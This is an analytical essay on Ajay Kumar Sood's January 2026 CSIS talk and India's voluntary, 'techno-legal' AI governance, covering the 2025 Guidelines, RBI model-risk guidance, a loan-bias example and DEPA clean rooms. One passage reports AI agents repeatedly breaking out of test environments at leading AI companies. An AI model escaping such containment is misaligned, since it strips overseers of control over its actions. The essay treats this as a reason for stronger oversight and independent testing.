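# Ajay Kumar Sood's January 2026 CSIS talk on India's trust-based AI governance

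## What Sood said, to whom, and how we know

Ajay Kumar Sood is the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) to the Government of India. On 30 January 2026 he spoke by video from New Delhi to a conference on AI policy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. He discussed India's approach to governing artificial intelligence, which the news agency IANS summed up as "trust-based". India had no general AI law when he spoke. Its policy was to rely on existing laws, voluntary commitments by companies, and safeguards that engineers build into AI systems. Sood had written the preface to the document setting out this policy.

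Sood is a physicist who worked on quantum materials and soft condensed matter at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. His office as Principal Scientific Adviser, which dates from 1999, advises the Prime Minister and cabinet on science, technology and innovation, according to the institute's *Prof Ajay K Sood appointed as Principal Scientific Adviser*. He started in 2022 and also chairs the Prime Minister's advisory council on the same subjects, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Ajay Kumar Sood*. He still held the post in late October 2026, when he promoted a science conclave in IANS's *PM Modi's vision essential for science and technology growth* (2026).

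As an adviser, Sood doesn't run AI policy, which is mostly the job of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). MeitY also houses the IndiaAI Mission, which the government launched in 2024 to pay for computing, data, models, skills and safety work. So the subsidised computing Sood described in Washington is part of another department's programme.

### The conference

CSIS billed the day as an "Official Pre-Summit Event" of the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi the following month. Governments have met at AI summits since 2023. France and India co-hosted the previous one in Paris in February 2025, and New Delhi's was the first in the Global South, roughly the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. The Press Information Bureau (2026), the Indian government's press office, counted more than 100 countries in the preparatory working groups.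 Rai (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, later put attendance at about 300,000 people, with delegations from over 80 countries. The Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, had used the same "official" label three days before CSIS did, for *Democratizing AI* (2026).

CSIS's *Exploring Global AI Policy Priorities Ahead of the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the ambassadors of India and France on the first panel, a State Department official on the second, and policy directors from Microsoft and Google on the third. An organisation called Fathom paid for the event and had a vice-president on the second panel. Sood was speaking to people India wanted at its summit, and in some cases wanted investment from, so one would expect him to present the policy as favourably as possible.

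Romesh Wadhwani, the software entrepreneur whose name is on CSIS's AI centre, gave the keynote, in which he compared four powers. He said Europe regulates first and innovates afterwards, while India is a land of "practical innovation" with relatively light regulation and no major law that slows AI down much. Wadhwani said these were personal impressions and not any government's view, but the audience had already heard him contrast Indian flexibility with European rules before Sood spoke.

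CSIS's published agenda does not list Sood. The Wadhwani Foundation's page about the conference (2026) lists a "Special Address" by him between the first and second panels, where CSIS had scheduled a half-hour coffee break. He may have been a late addition. He certainly spoke, because the South Asian Herald, a diaspora news site, ran a photograph of him addressing the room from India.

His exact words are harder to establish, because the printed record consists of two press reports. CSIS often publishes transcripts, as it did for *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), a conversation with the ministry's top civil servant, and for sessions of an earlier conference, *International AI Policy*. Its collection *India's AI Impact Summit* has an event page and a transcript for the Krishnan conversation, but only an event page for the 30 January conference.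 CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast* reissued the ambassadors' panel as an episode. Sood's staff don't seem to have publicised the address either. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's list of announcements has nothing between a white paper on 23 January and a recruitment notice on 2 February. The Wadhwani Foundation invites visitors to watch the sessions, so a recording presumably exists, and it would settle most of the questions of wording below.

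### The talk in two versions

One of the two is IANS's *India is pursuing trust-based AI governance vision*, filed from Washington on 31 January. The other, Jayaraman's (2026) *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 to Focus on "People, Planet, and Progress"* in the South Asian Herald, covers the whole conference and gives Sood five paragraphs.

Both accounts begin with the spread of AI. IANS quotes Sood's remark that AI is "no longer confined to isolated enterprise use cases", and Jayaraman adds that Sood had healthcare, financial services and mobility in mind. IANS reports that Sood then cited rising adoption, rising investment in generative AI and the growing energy demands of data centres. Jayaraman omits the investment but gives International Energy Agency estimates for the energy. He also lists areas in which Sood tied AI capability to competitiveness, including advanced semiconductors, cyber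 resilience and critical supply chains. The first item on that list appears as "computer", almost certainly a mishearing of "compute", meaning processing power.

Sood drew the talk's economic theme from these trends. IANS quotes him as saying that AI governance "is no longer a niche policy area" and has become "a core element of economic strategy, public trust, and sustainable development". Jayaraman quotes the first part as "no longer yet another niche policy area" and paraphrases the second in almost the same words that IANS quotes. This is decent evidence that Sood said roughly this, unless both reporters were working from the same handout.

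IANS's opening is a looser paraphrase, in which the reporter has Sood calling AI governance a core element of "national economic and strategic policy". "Strategic policy" suggests security and foreign affairs, which "economic strategy" does not. Jayaraman's list, which includes chips and supply chains, gives some support to the reading that includes security and foreign affairs. Even so, only the words about economic strategy can safely be attributed to Sood.

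On what India actually does about AI, IANS is nearly the only source, and almost all of it is paraphrase. According to the agency, Sood said that:

- India's approach focuses on safety, accountability, transparency and inclusion, and stays flexible so as to support innovation;
- the government carries out its AI policy through the IndiaAI Mission, with shared computing, data platforms, home-grown models and training for workers;
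- startups, researchers and universities get high-performance computing at a subsidised price, well below global averages;
- a national platform offers thousands of datasets and models;
- India is investing in AI education and takes part in international bodies that set AI standards;
- India had recently released a "National AI Governance Report" with a "techno-legal" approach, which combines legal oversight with technical solutions.

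IANS quotes only one full sentence of Sood's from this part, about the last item: "This enables innovation at scale while mitigating risks." Jayaraman reports none of this. The closest he comes is a remark that innovation and equitable benefit must move forward together.

The two accounts agree again on the summit. Sood wanted it to widen access to computing, data and foundational models (the large general-purpose systems on which developers build applications), so that these are "not concentrated in a few geographies or companies", as IANS quotes him. He wanted developing countries to take an active part, not just consume what others make. Both reporters also say he would judge success by whether capability turned into "widely shared public value", not by capability alone. Microsoft and Google were due to speak later that morning.

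Neither reporter quotes Sood as saying "trust-based", the phrase in IANS's headline, or "rather than rigid regulation". Both phrases come from the IANS reporter's first sentence. In the quotations from both reporters, Sood mentions trust twice, once as "public trust" in the line about economic strategy and once when he hopes that people will develop and deploy AI in an "equitable, safe and trustworthy way". He doesn't mention regulation in any of them. He may well have talked about it, since a news agency rarely invents its opening line, but the wording about rigid regulation is the reporter's summary and shouldn't be treated as a quotation from Sood.

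It's a fair summary of the policy, at least. When the government launched its AI guidelines in November 2025, Sood spoke of "risk mitigation within a flexible, adaptive system", and the guidelines' first principle is "Trust is the Foundation". Most of what IANS paraphrases rather than quotes closely matches documents that Sood's office or MeitY had published in the three months before the talk. Those documents are better evidence of the position than either news story, and Sood contributed to several of them.

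### The documents behind it

According to an annex in MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the government set up a high-level advisory group on AI in 2023 with the PSA as chair, and that group created a subcommittee on governance. USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), from a US–India business forum, dates the advisory group to 9 November 2023. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, gives the same date for the subcommittee and says that MeitY created it. The date hardly matters, but who created the subcommittee matters somewhat more, because on the ministry's own account the drafting began under Sood.

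USISPF also describes the advisory group's task as developing an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework", but two years later the process had produced guidelines with no legal force.

That outcome wasn't certain, because some factions in the government wanted more regulation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank. A member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council had published a report calling for "proactive regulatory intervention", and an official who worked on AI policy complained that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks. By then the government had asked Sood's office to consult the ministries and offer "strategic guidance" on regulation. So his office was working out a common position among people who disagreed some time before he presented one in Washington.

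The subcommittee, under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, published its draft in the first week of January 2025. The consultation closed on 27 February, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal. More than 2,500 submissions came in from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals.

In July 2025 MeitY formed a drafting committee to review them and write the final text. Ravindran chaired this one too, and Debjani Ghosh of the government think tank NITI Aayog and Sharad Sharma of the technology group iSPIRT also served on both bodies. People who had written the draft therefore helped judge the criticism of it, alongside new members such as the lawyer Rahul Matthan and several ministry officials. Sood was not a member. The annex gives one set of terms of reference for both bodies, which already included the themes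 of his January talk: a framework that promotes innovation and adoption while mitigating risks, "a foundation of trust", and guidance that makes business easier.

MeitY released the resulting India AI Governance Guidelines (the Guidelines) on 5 November 2025, and Sood formally unveiled them. In the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), he says their guiding principle is "Do No Harm", and Krishnan says the ministry's focus "remains on using existing legislation wherever possible".

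Sood's preface is the best single guide to his view of the policy. He describes a "techno-legal framework" supported by voluntary measures and digital public infrastructure (DPI). DPI means shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange that public bodies and private firms can both build on. The examples in Krishnan's foreword are Aadhaar, the national identity system, UPI, which handles instant payments, and DigiLocker, which stores official documents. Sood also names dangers in the preface, including deepfakes, misinformation, algorithmic bias and threats to national security. Neither report of his CSIS talk has him naming any of these, though the reporters could have left them out as easily as he could.

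Sood also had a stake in the Guidelines, which proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators. The PSA was to chair the group, according to a client summary by the law firm JSA (2025), so Sood would have moved from advising on the policy to leading its coordination.

Sood's office, the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, had meanwhile devoted the September 2025 issue of its magazine, *Vigyan Dhara* (2025), to AI, with a foreword by Sood and chapters on policy priorities, DPI and the coming summit. A series of white papers followed. Jain (2025), a policy fellow in the office, wrote the first, *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure*, dated 29 December. It covers the cheap computing and the national data platform that Sood talked about a month later, and Jain, like Sood, complains that a handful of firms hold the key resources. The next paper,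 "Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework" (hereafter "the white paper"), came out on 23 January 2026, one week before the talk (IANS, *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*).

IANS has Sood mentioning a "National AI Governance Report", but none of these documents has that title. The white paper fits best, given its timing and the word "techno-legal", but he could have meant the Guidelines, which also recommend techno-legal measures and which their authors call a report. The Guidelines are a ministry's published framework, though not a binding one. The white papers have less standing, since the office describes them in a note at the front of Jain's paper as explanatory documents and asks readers not to treat the views in them as its formal policy positions. If Sood meant the white paper, either he or the reporter gave a discussion document the name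 of a national report.

On 8 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised the next official paper, a consultation paper on AI, within a month, but it was still delayed on 6 December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

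## What "trust-based" governance means

The closest thing to an official definition of "trust-based" is the first of the Guidelines' seven principles, "Trust is the Foundation". The drafting committee called these principles sutras, after the Sanskrit word for a short, memorable rule. In MeitY's text, the committee says India won't get the benefits of AI at scale without trust. It wants trust in the technology, in the organisations that build it, in the institutions that supervise them, and in people to use it responsibly.

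A committee of India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI, 2025), first published the seven sutras in August 2025 to guide AI in finance. Three months later, MeitY's committee adapted them for the whole economy. Four people, including Ravindran and Matthan, sat on both committees. In finance, a strong regulator could support the principle, since the RBI licenses and inspects banks and can fine them, but many of the firms that the Guidelines cover have no such regulator.

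### Who trusts whom

The sutra lists things that people ought to be able to trust, but it's vague about who does the trusting. "Trust-based governance" could mean any of the following:

- the public trusts AI enough to use it;
- AI, and the firms behind it, deserve the public's trust;
- the government trusts firms to behave well without legal compulsion;
- citizens trust regulators to step in when AI does harm.

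A country can have any of these without the others. Many people trust a chatbot's medical advice when they shouldn't, and a government may well trust companies that the public doesn't.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has written about the difference between trust and deserved trust since her BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust* (2002). In O'Neill's view, more trust is a poor goal because people also trust swindlers. O'Neill would rather people trusted those who deserve it and distrusted those who don't, which requires evidence they can understand and check. O'Neill breaks trustworthiness down into honesty, competence and reliability, and judges these for a particular task. For example, a bank may be very good at keeping deposits safe but bad at judging who will repay a loan. O'Neill is also sceptical of transparency for its own sake, since publishing documents does little for readers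 who can't assess them.

Trust in the technology itself also requires separating trust from mere reliance, as the philosopher Annette Baier did in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Someone we trust can betray us, while something we only rely on, such as a shelf, can only fail. A credit-scoring model is closer to the shelf. It can be reliable or unreliable but not honest, so trusting it mostly means trusting the people who built, tested and installed it.

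On this account the first sutra is mainly about getting the public to trust AI. The committee says it wants trust because innovation and adoption will stagnate without it, and it recommends increasing "societal trust" through training and publicity campaigns. A publicity campaign can raise trust in a bad product as easily as in a good one, but the committee does address whether AI deserves trust under other sutras, such as Accountability and Understandable by Design. It also says that regulators must enforce existing law promptly and consistently if people are to trust the system, which concerns trust in regulators.

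The sutra doesn't mention the government's trust in firms, but the scheme depends heavily on it because most of the safeguards are voluntary. This is also most likely what the IANS reporter meant by "trust-based", since the phrase appears right beside "rather than rigid regulation".

### The safeguards, and how many existed

If the government relies on firms to behave well, somebody has to check that they do. The committee proposed about eight ways of checking. On 15 February 2026, two weeks after Sood's talk, the government published an explainer from MeitY that listed nearly all of them as recommendations rather than existing measures. The government also conceded in the explainer that voluntary frameworks have no legal force, that it isn't clear how liability is divided between developers, deployers and users, and that users often have no effective way to complain.

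Voluntary commitments are the base of the scheme. A firm adopts a code of practice, follows a technical standard or certifies its own compliance, and faces no legal penalty if it stops. The committee would ask little of low-risk applications beyond transparency reports and a complaints channel, and more of those in health or finance. It proposed four incentives for joining in:

- access to regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled trials with some legal immunity;
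- public recognition, such as government certificates or ratings;
- technical help and toolkits;
- venture capital directed towards responsible firms.

It also counted on competitors, civil society and parliamentary committees to keep up the pressure. Some of the codes and standards predate the Guidelines. NASSCOM, the software industry's association, had a playbook for developers, and the Bureau of Indian Standards had published 26 standards on AI and data, all Indian editions of international standards. The incentives were newer, and the committee's action plan left pilot sandboxes for the medium term.

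Transparency reports and audits are supposed to supply the evidence. A firm publishes its assessment of a system's likely effects, or the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave). An auditor, or the firm itself, then checks the system against a standard. The government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre already had a voluntary standard for rating fairness. But firms may give sensitive reports to regulators in confidence and may certify themselves. By O'Neill's test, this is evidence for the regulator at best, and everyone else still has to trust what they are told.

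The committee also wanted every organisation that deploys AI to run a complaints channel in several languages, with reasonably quick replies. Its recommendation uses the word "mandate", which is firmer than its language elsewhere, but the document is non-binding. India's IT rules give people a way to complain about deepfakes and other synthetic content online, but that doesn't help someone refused a job or a loan because of a model's output.

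The incident database matters because it's how the government would find out what is going wrong. Firms, public bodies and individuals would report cases in which AI caused harm. Sector regulators could run local databases in a common format, and a national one would draw on them. The committee wanted firms to be able to report in confidence and without fear of penalties, so that they have less reason to hide their failures. This seems sensible, but if the public never learns which firm was at fault, that firm faces little of the reputational pressure that the committee relies on elsewhere.

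The database doesn't seem to have been running by late 2026. That September, Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, called for mandatory incident reporting, independent checks and tiered rules on access. They were reacting to AI agents repeatedly breaking out of test environments at leading AI companies. Only ten months earlier, a committee chaired by Ravindran had recommended voluntary, penalty-free reporting. His new position is a notable shift, even if he had a different kind of AI in mind.

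Human oversight means that a person can review or overrule a system before it does damage. Some systems, such as those used in algorithmic trading, act too fast for that, so the committee suggested automatic circuit breakers for them. Outside finance, this was still mostly a recommendation in late 2026.

It is unclear whether the AI Safety Institute (AISI) existed. In the foreword to the Guidelines, Krishnan wrote that the IndiaAI Mission had already instituted it, and Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) also describes it as established. A week after that article, Hindustan Times published an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). Both could be right, depending on what one expects of such a body. The committee describes AISI as a possible hub for work done elsewhere and suggests ten functions for it, including drafting standards,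 training officials and representing India abroad. People usually want a safety institute to test powerful models, but AISI could perform most of these functions without testing any.

The committee said that AISI should test AI systems, but there is little sign that the institute was doing so independently and at scale. In September 2026 Ravindran and Joshi still saw a need for experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". Chetan Mangalwedhe, the founder of TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard that the ability to test systems independently was more urgent than another set of principles.

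The last safeguard is graded liability. Under the Guidelines, a firm's responsibility for harm depends on its function (whether it developed, deployed or merely used the system), the level of risk it could anticipate, and how much care it took. The committee listed clear liability rules among its short-term priorities, but the government's February explainer still described the question as unsettled. If a careful firm causes harm anyway, and its care reduces its responsibility, the committee doesn't say who bears the rest of the loss, though the RBI's committee answered that question, at least for banks.

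### A bank that wrongly refuses loans

Suppose a bank buys an AI model from a software company to decide on small loans. The company trained it mostly on city borrowers, and it underrates applicants from one rural district. A thousand people from the district apply in a year. They are as likely to repay as anyone else, and a sound model would refuse 200 of them. This one refuses 400. (The figures are invented.)

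The error is hard to notice. To each of the 400, the refusal looks like any other, and none of them can see the pattern. The bank has the data, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the mistake produces no bad loans to alert anyone. To find the error, someone has to compare refusal rates across groups and ask whether the differences are justified. Under the Guidelines alone, the bank decides whether to do this.

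That changed for banks on 3 December 2026, when the RBI issued guidance on the risks of the models that lenders use. Its previous guidance on credit risk models dated from 2002. According to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026), a bank should now arrange independent validation of a model even if the seller supplies a certificate, and the risk committee of its board should approve any high-risk model. Staff should review the outputs for anomalies and be able to override the system or switch it off. The RBI had already called for every AI model to have an immediate shutdown in a June draft, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). The guidance is worded as what banks "should" do, but a bank would be unwise to ignore its own supervisor's guidance.

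Even so, a validator would find this fault only by checking this particular district. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, told Business Standard that tests of foreign models need to account for Indian conditions such as language, caste, religion and income. His company has an interest in more testing, but the loan example supports his point, because a model can pass a standard fairness test for men and women and still treat applicants from one rural district unfairly.

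Once the bank knows, it could report the case to the national incident database, if one existed, but the Guidelines wouldn't require it to. India does require organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours, but that rule probably doesn't apply here because nobody has hacked the model. The RBI's committee proposed a separate incident reporting system for finance, which would cover biased results, and drafted a sample form. When the RBI issued its December guidance, it said further AI-specific requirements might follow but gave no date.

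The bank is also responsible for fixing the model. It can't pass that responsibility to the software company, because the RBI holds lenders accountable for what their models do, including those they buy. The RBI's committee expected a bank to find the root cause and prevent similar harm. Its recommendation on liability doesn't settle whether the bank must also reconsider the 400 people, which is probably what they would care about most.

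The Reserve Bank of India's committee called customer protection "non-negotiable" and said that a bank must fully compensate consumers for their losses, however careful it had been. The committee was lenient only about punishment by the supervisor. It said that if the bank had followed the prescribed safeguards, such as incident reporting, independent audits and regular red-teaming, a first failure shouldn't automatically bring full supervisory action, and the supervisor should give the bank a reasonable chance to put things right. The committee limited this "tolerant" stance to first or one-off errors, and ruled it out for repeated breaches, gross negligence and failure to fix a known problem. It reasoned that if regulators punish every mistake, developers will restrict their systems so much that the systems stop being useful.

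This split improves on MeitY's version of graded liability because the victim's compensation doesn't depend on how careful the bank was. MeitY's committee also cited the tolerant stance, and added that "rule of law is paramount" and that individual regulators must decide how to enforce their rules. But the split would be hard to apply. In the loan case, the model made 200 wrong decisions over a year, and it isn't obvious whether they count as one error or 200. If they count as one, the bank can be lenient with itself for a long time before a second error is counted.

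Compensation is difficult too, because a sound model would also have refused about half of the 400, and nobody can say for certain which half. An applicant would also have to show what she lost by being refused, perhaps the interest she paid to a moneylender instead. It isn't certain that someone the bank turned away counts as its customer. Existing law offers limited help. MeitY's committee drew up an illustrative table that matches AI harms to Indian statutes. It lists four statutes for discrimination in hiring, covering disability, transgender people, wages, and the Scheduled Castes and Tribes, but has no row for discrimination in lending. Consumer law may apply, since it covers deficient service.

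The RBI's committee suggested lighter compliance rules for small loans, for example those under ₹100,000. It argued that current demands for validating AI models discourage lenders from serving first-time borrowers. It also insisted that lenders explain their decisions well enough to rule out direct or indirect discrimination. Still, the people in the example would fall under the lighter rules, and they are among those least able to contest a refusal.

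### The argument for starting with trust

The government's case for this approach rests on three claims:

1. People and businesses won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it.
2. Voluntary measures can earn that trust.
3. At this stage, heavy rules would cost India more in lost innovation than they would save in harm.

If all three hold, it makes sense to begin with voluntary measures and keep binding rules in reserve.

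The claim about adoption is probably right for products that people choose freely, but much AI reaches people who have no choice. The loan applicants didn't adopt the bank's model, and their distrust wouldn't stop the bank from using it. Businesses have also adopted AI widely without waiting for safeguards. MeitY's February explainer reports that nearly 90 per cent of Indian startups use AI in some form, at a time when the government admitted that complaints channels and liability rules were lacking.

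The claim that voluntary measures can earn trust is the weakest of the three. They can work for a firm that wants to behave well and needs to prove it, especially if an independent body issues the certificate. They do much less about a firm that doesn't care, which can refuse to sign, or sign and do nothing. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, published by IDSA, a defence think tank in New Delhi, makes a similar point about international AI agreements, many of which lack enforceability or accountability. It notes that nobody can punish companies for breaking the safety commitments they signed at the 2024 Seoul summit. IDSA still favours voluntary mechanisms, as long as somebody can hold the signatories to account.

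Padmanabhuni told Business Standard that India needs an independent regulator "with actual teeth" for high-risk and frontier AI (the most capable systems), one that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay releases. Without such powers, he said, an industry body is little more than a coordination forum.

Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, objects from the perspective of the person harmed. His main case comes from Telangana, a state in southern India, where a computer system called Samagra Vedika decided which families qualified for welfare. A widow in Hyderabad lost her subsidised rice because the system had confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. Officials believed the system, and no law required them to review her case. She was one of thousands whose families lost benefits and had to prove that they were poor.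 Pattanaik also cites an international index of AI policy for the general point that soft law can build consensus but can't create binding rights.

I find this objection hard to answer with voluntary measures, because the body at fault was a government.

A state welfare office has no use for venture capital or government certificates, and the families couldn't switch to another provider. Pattanaik complains that nearly all of India's existing AI rules apply to platforms and private companies, and wants a law that holds the state to the same standard.

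The claim that heavy rules do harm has more support. TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans* reports that Sanjay Malhotra, the RBI's governor, told banks in August 2026 that AI can approve loans that humans would have turned down. If he is right, a rule that keeps such a model out of use also harms the people who would have received those loans, and they are as invisible as the 200 in the example. Mangalwedhe adds that India mostly deploys models from other countries, so a blanket law would burden startups that only build on them.

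But none of them puts a figure on the costs, and the comparison is only between voluntary measures and heavy rules. A narrow duty to explain a refusal, or to have a person review it, would be far cheaper than a licensing system, and it would have helped both the widow and the loan applicants. Mangalwedhe himself wants rules to be voluntary for those who build models but binding for those who use them in hiring, credit, insurance and public services. Padmanabhuni would also keep voluntary standards for low-risk uses. So some people in industry who worry about over-regulation would still accept binding rules for a case like the bank's.

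The committee never presented voluntary measures as permanent. It wrote that as the industry matures, some of them "may be converted into mandatory baseline requirements" for regulators to enforce. JSA's *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025) therefore advised companies to use the period to regulate themselves before binding rules arrive. By July 2026, Krishnan was speaking of safeguards that AI platforms "must follow", though he still didn't want regulation to stifle innovation (IANS, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026).

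Whether this is a good reply depends on what would trigger the change. The committee set no deadline and no threshold of harm. It expected voluntary measures to produce the evidence for binding rules, but much of that evidence was to come from the incident database, and firms could choose whether to report to it. The government would struggle to tell whether a shortage of reports meant that AI was doing little harm or that firms weren't reporting it.

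The best evidence that the change can happen comes from finance. The RBI went from its committee's report to guidance for lenders in about sixteen months, and it already had the staff and legal powers to follow up on that guidance. The families affected by Samagra Vedika had no comparable regulator to turn to.

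## The techno-legal approach: building legal rules into AI systems

Most of the safeguards in the Guidelines work only if firms keep their promises. Supporters of the techno-legal approach want to rely less on those promises by building legal requirements into the system itself, so that it blocks a breach or at least records it. For example, if a hospital may share a patient's file only with permission, the software won't release the file until it finds a valid permission.

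Sood promoted this idea before his CSIS talk. In December 2025 he chaired a roundtable on it, which the Free Press Journal's *India Ready To Adopt Techno-Legal Approach To AI Governance* (2025) reported under his name. Ravindran attended, as did a MeitY official and a volunteer from iSPIRT, which designed much of the system described below, according to AI Spectrum India's *India charts techno legal path for responsible AI governance*.

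### Which report Sood meant

Sood mentioned a "National AI Governance Report" at CSIS. The timing suggests he meant the white paper, but his wording suggests the Guidelines, in which MeitY's committee called a techno-legal approach useful "to enable innovation at scale while mitigating risks to individuals and society". IANS quotes a sentence from Sood on the subject that repeats six of those words in a row, though this isn't proof because speechwriters reuse phrases.

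Officials also applied the word "techno-legal" to the Guidelines as a whole, as in a Press Information Bureau document from February 2026. Sood could also have meant the subcommittee's earlier draft, "Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development", which recommended a techno-legal approach, according to a legal guide from Chambers. But by January 2026 that draft was a year old and the Guidelines had replaced it, so he probably meant the Guidelines, though this is far from certain.

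In the Guidelines, MeitY's committee treats techno-legal measures as a supplement to laws and voluntary measures, to be used "where appropriate". Sood's office goes further in the white paper, defining the approach as an "ecosystem-wide model" that embeds governance in AI systems by default, as IANS reported. In his preface to the Guidelines, Sood likewise reverses the committee's order and makes voluntary measures the supplement. So even if he was citing the Guidelines in Washington, his own view seems closer to the white paper.

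### What "techno-legal" means

MeitY's committee defines a techno-legal approach as one that "uses technology architectures to embed legal requirements directly into system design". The committee summarizes this as "digital architecture enforces what law requires".

Take a rule that a developer must delete patient records within a year of receiving them. There are several ways to get the developer to do it:

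- With ordinary regulation, a law sets the deadline, and a regulator fines a developer who misses it, provided the regulator finds out.
- A technical standard describes how to delete records so that nobody can recover them. Developers have to follow it only if a law or contract says so.
- With voluntary self-regulation, the developer promises to delete the records and faces no legal penalty if it doesn't.
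- In a techno-legal system, the hospital encrypts the records before sending them, and software destroys the key after a year.

In the last case, the developer can't miss the deadline unless it copied the records while it could still read them. Much of the engineering described below is meant to prevent such copying.

The techno-legal approach still needs a law or contract to supply the rule and a standard to supply a format that everyone's software can read. The Guidelines don't require firms to join such a system, though a firm that does join can't easily break the rules built into it. The committee lists techno-legal measures, along with audits and transparency reports, among the ways to hold firms to their voluntary commitments.

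iSPIRT has written the fullest defence of the approach. In iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation 2.0* (2025), its volunteers say regulators should require an outcome, such as privacy in AI training, and leave developers free to choose the technique. They argue that a rule naming a particular technology would soon go out of date, and that a regulator can't list every risk of a fast-changing technology in advance. This is sensible, but it sits uneasily with a condition they had set earlier, in iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation*, where they wrote that software can automate a policy as long as its rules are "unambiguous and computable". "Preserve privacy" is neither. Somebody has to turn it into a number or a yes-or-no test before software can enforce it, and if the developer does this, the developer is writing part of its own regulation.

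### The white paper

In its white paper, Sood's office argues against relying on conventional rules alone. AI systems change after release, spread quickly and cross borders, so "command-and-control" laws can't keep up, according to a summary by the Independent Directors Databank (2026). DT Next's *Flagging governance risks* also reports that existing laws, such as the Information Technology Act and the data protection act, apply largely after the harm has happened. Sood's office preferred controls inside AI systems, anchored in the laws India already has, to a new AI law, as Bansal (2026) explains in *Why India’s Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law*.

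The white paper spreads these controls over five stages of a system's life, beginning with data collection and data protection, according to a law firm's summary, AMLEGALS's *Top 14 Insights from “Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance”*. Permission systems decide which data a developer may use. Synthetic data, meaning artificial records with the same statistical patterns as real ones, lets developers do some of their work without using real people's records. Privacy-enhancing technologies protect real records while a model trains on them. "AI firewalls", which appear in DSCI's *Summary of Office of PSA's Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance* (2026), protect a model in use. Such a filter typically inspects the model's inputs and outputs, and could stop a hospital chatbot from printing a patient's phone number. Machine unlearning would come last, removing the influence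 of a particular record from a model that has already learned from it.

Audit trails recur throughout the techno-legal approach. AMLEGALS's summary lists them as one of the white paper's four "pillars", along with standardised automatic checks, low-cost compliance through public infrastructure, and readiness for future technology.

These controls are at very different stages of development. Banks and websites have used permission systems for years, while iSPIRT's own volunteers call machine unlearning "an unsolved computer science problem" in *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy*. The government is funding research on machine unlearning, which it listed with synthetic data among the themes of eight IndiaAI Mission projects in an answer to the Parliament of India.

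Vision IAS's *White Paper on ‘Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework’* (2026) lists several difficulties that Sood's office acknowledged. Privacy protections can reduce a system's performance, and compliance measures can make it less accurate. Countries' rules differ, which complicates any system that operates across borders. It is also hard to distinguish an AI system's users from its subjects. In a hospital, for example, the doctor uses the model and the patient is its subject, so requiring the user's permission may mean getting it from the wrong person.

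### A patient's permission

The main Indian example of this approach is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA). iSPIRT conceived it in 2016, NITI Aayog published a discussion paper on it in 2020, and it came into use for financial data in 2021. The name now refers to two systems that treat individuals very differently.

The original moves one person's data with that person's consent. For example, a bank customer who wants a loan can have her statements sent to a lender. She gives permission through a digital token, which iSPIRT calls a consent artifact. The token records what data she is sharing, for what purpose and for how long.

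A hospital could use the same design. If a patient wanted a specialist elsewhere to see her blood tests for a second opinion, her token would permit access to those tests, for that purpose, for, say, 30 days. A request from the specialist's software for her psychiatric notes, or for the blood tests on day 31, would fail because no valid token covered it.

Once the specialist has the blood tests, though, the token can't control what happens to them. iSPIRT's volunteers make this criticism of their own system, writing that a borrower who shares her statements can't see whether the lender only computes a credit score or also studies her habits to sell her other products.

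Their remedy is a newer system that gives the recipient an answer but not the data. iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing* describes the system's first production use, in which a commercial bank and a financial technology firm check whether one of the firm's customers already has an account at the bank. The check is very simple, but it shows that the method can work outside a laboratory.

### A hospital's records

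DEPA for AI Training handles data in bulk and doesn't use patients' tokens. Suppose a startup wants to build a model that predicts which tuberculosis patients will relapse, so that nurses can call them. It needs records from thousands of patients, and a large hospital has them. The steps in this hypothetical example follow the published design.

The hospital, which the designers call a training data provider, first removes names and identity numbers and describes the dataset on a "dataset card". The hospital and the startup then sign an electronic contract that software can read. According to Makhana Mornings' *MeitY launches handbook for controlled AI training* (2026), in architecture documents from 2023 these contracts specify the datasets, the duration, the limits on use and the terms for revoking access.

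Next the hospital encrypts the records and sends them to a "confidential clean room", a computing environment in which special hardware keeps data unreadable even to the people who run the machines. The clean room gets the key only after the hardware proves which program it is running, a step called attestation. If the startup has swapped the agreed training program for one that copies files, the proof doesn't match and the records stay locked.

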